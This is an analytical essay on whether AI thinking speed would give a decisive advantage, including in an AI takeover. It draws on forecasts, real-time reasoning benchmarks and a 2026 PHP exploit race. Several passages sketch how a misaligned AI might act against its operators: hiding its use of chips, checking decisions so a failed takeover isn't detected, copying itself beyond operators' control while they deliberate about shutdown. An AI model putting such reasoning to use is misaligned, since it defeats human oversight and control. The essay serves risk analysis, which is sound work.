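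In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, faster minds would speed up almost everything else.

More minds aren't a full substitute for faster ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, says that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. The tenfold speedup is an overestimate, because web pages wouldn't load any faster for the sped-up person.

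In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He notes in a footnote that AI systems already had roughly this speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. The figure therefore measures reading and writing speed, and it dates from about when long hidden reasoning was becoming common. GPT-6 Astra averages 27,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, which take ten minutes to write. If the visible answer is one page, the user waits 30 times as long as the 20 seconds in the footnote.

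Amodei expects AI to speed up finished work less than reading and writing. The essay predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup, even with millions of copies of the AI at work. Cells take days or weeks to grow, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both average 100 years of progress per year, but a decade leaves time for the first experiments to finish, after which many projects can advance at once.

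*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and, in one of two endings, lose control of the resulting AI. Its supplements measure speed in two ways, one of which is how fast the AI writes. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Dean equates this with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. The detailed table for the same quarter lists only 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 320 words per second, which is 32 times human speed.

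AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* measures speed by how long an AI takes to finish a task, not how fast it writes or thinks. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that could use 5% of a company's computing budget to run 30 agents for every research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time a human takes. Together, the agents would do about 900 times as much coding as the engineers. The definition doesn't cover deciding what to code.

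Dean's table starts in early 2027 at 230 tokens per second, more than twice the standard speed of the strongest public models in November 2026. The forecast assumes specialised chips, so its writing speeds are optimistic but not absurd. Inferring completion times from writing speeds is harder, because an AI that writes 32 times as fast as a person thinks finishes only 3.2 times as fast if it needs ten times as many words.

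In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that the country of geniuses could arrive within one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century (Fortune, 2026). Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers from Amodei's descriptions that such AI could do all or virtually all AI research without human help. The *AI 2027* team added a disclaimer in December 2025 that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Even in the team's scenario, takeover isn't instant. AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), with Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, covers why it takes so long.

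### The case against a decisive speed advantage

Measured completion times suggest a counterargument:

1. Hard strategic tasks, such as outmanoeuvring a government, need long reasoning and many steps.
2. The reasoning and the steps take an AI about as long as the work takes an expert.
3. An AI can buy back the time only by using more chips, which are scarce.
4. AI workers would therefore have no decisive speed advantage.

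The first premise is plausible but hard to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. AI and human completion times can't yet be compared for work like this, because the agents don't produce an acceptable result. A future system that succeeds might need very long chains of reasoning, or it might find a good plan as quickly as GPT-6 Astra finds the right formula in physics.

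The second premise, that AI takes "about as long as an expert", is the weakest because it holds for only part of the range. AI was much slower than experts on unfamiliar games and about 33 times as fast on the Bun translation. In professional work, much of the delay came from people reviewing the results, and an AI acting against people's wishes wouldn't wait for their approval. Without review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals in GDPval.

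But GPT-5's work was better than the professional's only 39% of the time, and an AI can't simply retry a failed takeover, because the failure may alert people. Suppose a plan depends on ten decisions. If the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. If careful checking raises each decision to 99%, the whole plan works 90% of the time. But if checking takes nine times as long as deciding, an AI that was 30 times as fast as an expert becomes only 3 times as fast. Human planners also check their work, so the AI would lose less of its speed advantage than this, but an AI with a lot to lose still has good reason to work slowly.

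Dean's figures show both the strength and the weakness of the third premise. A thousand of the specialised chips forecast for 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a model at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Writing 30 times as fast therefore reduces the number of copies by more than 99% and total output by 93%.

Urgent decisions don't need a thousand copies, however. By the same figures, ten chips could run ten fast copies. Dean expects the company to use the equivalent of about 4,000 such chips for automated research in early 2027. Ten chips would be 0.25% of that, and the rest could run 1.7 million slow copies. The fast speed is probably too high, since it assumes that ten chips can exchange data without delay, and Erdil found that this delay is what limits large installations. But even at half that speed, reserving a little fast hardware for emergencies would take up little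 of the total capacity. An AI hiding its activities would have fewer chips to choose from, though it might be easy to hide the use of ten among thousands.

Cheaper tokens increase the number of attempts a company can run at once more than they increase the speed of each attempt. Amodei notes that larger models had made AI slower and better chips had made it faster, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds works out to about 33 tokens per second. Two years later, Claude Opus 5.5 writes less than three times as fast.

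Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an AI can have an advantage without being faster at each task. An AI that works at an expert's pace without stopping does 4.2 times as much work per week as a full-time employee. A million of them would do the work of 4.2 million employees if the work can be divided. If each decision depends on the one before it, a million would finish no sooner than one.

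A million copies of a model should be compared with a large organisation, since both work in parallel. Organisations lose time to hiring, training and handovers. Copies of a model need no hiring and share the same training, but the agent teams at Anthropic and Moonshot still had to brief one another and combine their results. Nobody knows how much time a million agents would lose to this coordination compared with a government.

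### Decisions under a running clock

Most tests pause the environment while the agent thinks, but in a conflict the other side keeps acting. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in three games that continue while they think. The agent has to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cook with a partner who acts independently. The game advances one step in the time it takes the agent to write a set number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, it does nothing or keeps going in the same direction.

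Wen and colleagues compared three agents built on DeepSeek's models. The reactive agent answers within the time allowed for each move, and the planning agent reasons for as long as it needs. AgileThinker runs a fast model and a slow one at the same time, and the fast model can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning before it acts.

When the time per move fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the maximum, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. Making the games harder lowered the reactive agent's score the most, from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game, the planning agent based its moves on where the snake had been when it started reasoning. The snake had moved by the time the agent acted, and the snake crashed into a wall.

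These games were extremely slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took 0.047 seconds per token, so generating 4,000 tokens took about three minutes. Wen and colleagues also ran the games against a real clock, with six minutes per move, so a full game of 100 moves would last ten hours. The planning agent scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in the snake game and 0.00 in the kitchen game, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89.

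Much of this slowness may come from how developers train models. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on road-crossing and snake games in real time. They added each new game state to the model's context while it was reasoning, and gradually cut the time per move from 1,600 tokens to as few as 50.

They then tested it on a task it hadn't trained on, crossing the road and coming back. At 50 tokens per move, it won 69.3% of the games. The same model trained with the clock stopped won none, because a car always hit it while it was still reasoning. Another version, trained to answer within the limit every time, won 24.2% and lost the rest through bad moves.

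At 75 tokens per second, a model generates 50 tokens in two thirds of a second, less than the 0.87 seconds people took per action in Tang and colleagues' games. So a model can learn to reason briefly at roughly a human player's pace. But Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games and counted tokens rather than seconds. Their training also slows the game down at first, which isn't possible in the physical world.

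A faster answer also has to be good enough. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, had versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trade in a simulated stock market that gave better prices to those that responded sooner. They made the models faster by storing their weights in fewer bits:

| Model size | Weights | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
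| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, a fifth of layers at 4 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, two fifths of layers at 4 | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The larger model earned more as compression made it faster, until further compression made its decisions worse. The smaller model was faster but lost money. The test used one day's prices for two stocks, so the returns don't predict what the models would earn in a real market.

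In the fighting game Street Fighter, speed mattered more than quality, but only up to a point. A model with 3 billion parameters did best, responding in 195 milliseconds. A model half that size responded in 142 milliseconds but played worse. The game accepts about five actions per second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds gives no extra advantage. Institutions can impose similar limits over much longer periods. If a court next sits on Monday, a lawyer who finishes a filing on Friday night gets a decision no sooner than one who finishes on Sunday.

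### Slow plans and fast races

An AI's thinking speed may hardly matter for a plan that takes months. If a project needs 300 hours of expert planning and six months of waiting for construction, deliveries and other people, an AI that plans ten times as fast as an expert finishes only about 11 days sooner than one that works nonstop at an expert's pace. That delay matters little if nobody notices the plan, because the AI then has no deadline.

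Computer security can be much more urgent. In October 2026, attackers raced to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, while website owners raced to fix them. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports a severity of 9.2 out of 10 and says details leaked before the planned announcement.

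*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that the PHP team scheduled its fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October and released them that day. Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts became widespread soon after the fixes came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Early reports didn't establish how many organisations the attackers had broken into.

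A software fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose this takes a person ten hours and an AI one hour, and a website needs twelve hours to install the fix. The site is then exposed to the person for two hours and to the AI for eleven. Making the AI another ten times faster would add only 54 minutes of exposure. If the website's owners installed the fix in 30 minutes instead of twelve hours, the person and the slower AI would both find the flaw too late to use it.

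Attackers could exploit the PHP flaw before the fix was released. Even a site that updated immediately had been exposed for four days, so learning of the flaw early gave attackers more time than faster reasoning could have saved them. Website owners had few alternatives to updating. When someone suggested that switching off one PHP feature might be enough, a PHP developer replied that only an update would work. Some sites went offline until they could install it. Taking a server offline protects it at once and requires no analysis, but someone must have the authority to order it.

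AI could help both attackers and defenders in such a race. It could write and test a fix in minutes, but the owners of millions of servers would each have to install it, and an attacker needs to find only the servers that still lack it. A moderate speed advantage at the right moment could therefore do more damage than a much larger one during months of planning.

### Why equal speed wouldn't make AI safe

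AI systems could be dangerous even if they took as long as experts on every task. Claude's attack on HAWK mattered because reviewers hadn't found it in two years, and it would have mattered as much if it had taken 600 hours instead of 60. An AI could also do harm because it was more persuasive than people, because it ran in far more copies, or because people had given it control of something important.

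Even if an AI took as long as a human expert to finish a task, people couldn't keep up with what it was doing. At 75 tokens per second, a model writes in two hours what a supervisor would need about 28 hours to read. Agents write less when they spend part of the time waiting for tools, but someone supervising even a few of them would still have to rely on samples, summaries or other AI systems.

A high speed ratio is not enough to make takeover feasible. At a ratio of 100, an AI can do 100 hours of expert work while its operators hold a one-hour meeting about whether to switch it off. That helps the AI only if it can act on the results, for instance by copying itself to computers the operators don't control. It would need access, money or people willing to help, and it would have to avoid mistakes that would expose it. It would also need a goal that a takeover would serve.

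### How organisations limit the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms more than the speed of AI progress will. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's 2009 view that brain power is the main limit.

Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If trials take up eight of the ten years needed for a new drug, finding the drug instantly saves two years, while halving the trials saves four. They therefore start with the bottleneck and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could shorten the trials. Amodei partly agrees that institutions cause delay. He notes that Covid vaccines took nine months to approve and argues that two would have been enough, but he expects intelligent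 systems to find ways around most such obstacles over time.

These claims are about how society adopts AI, so they apply only partly to takeover. If armies, banks and power companies are slow to let AI make decisions, a misbehaving AI has less to control. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where safety is critical. But an AI could break into a computer system even if the system's owner hasn't adopted AI.

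Slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves, as the outdated PHP servers show, so the delays that hold back the useful effects of AI can also give an attacker more time. Whether slow institutions make takeover less likely overall depends on whether an AI would need them to cooperate or would only need them not to notice.

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI models with human intentions is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. For a website, resilience could mean automatic updates, tested backups and a standing rule about who may take the service offline. The owners can take weeks to set these up and still respond within minutes when an attack begins.
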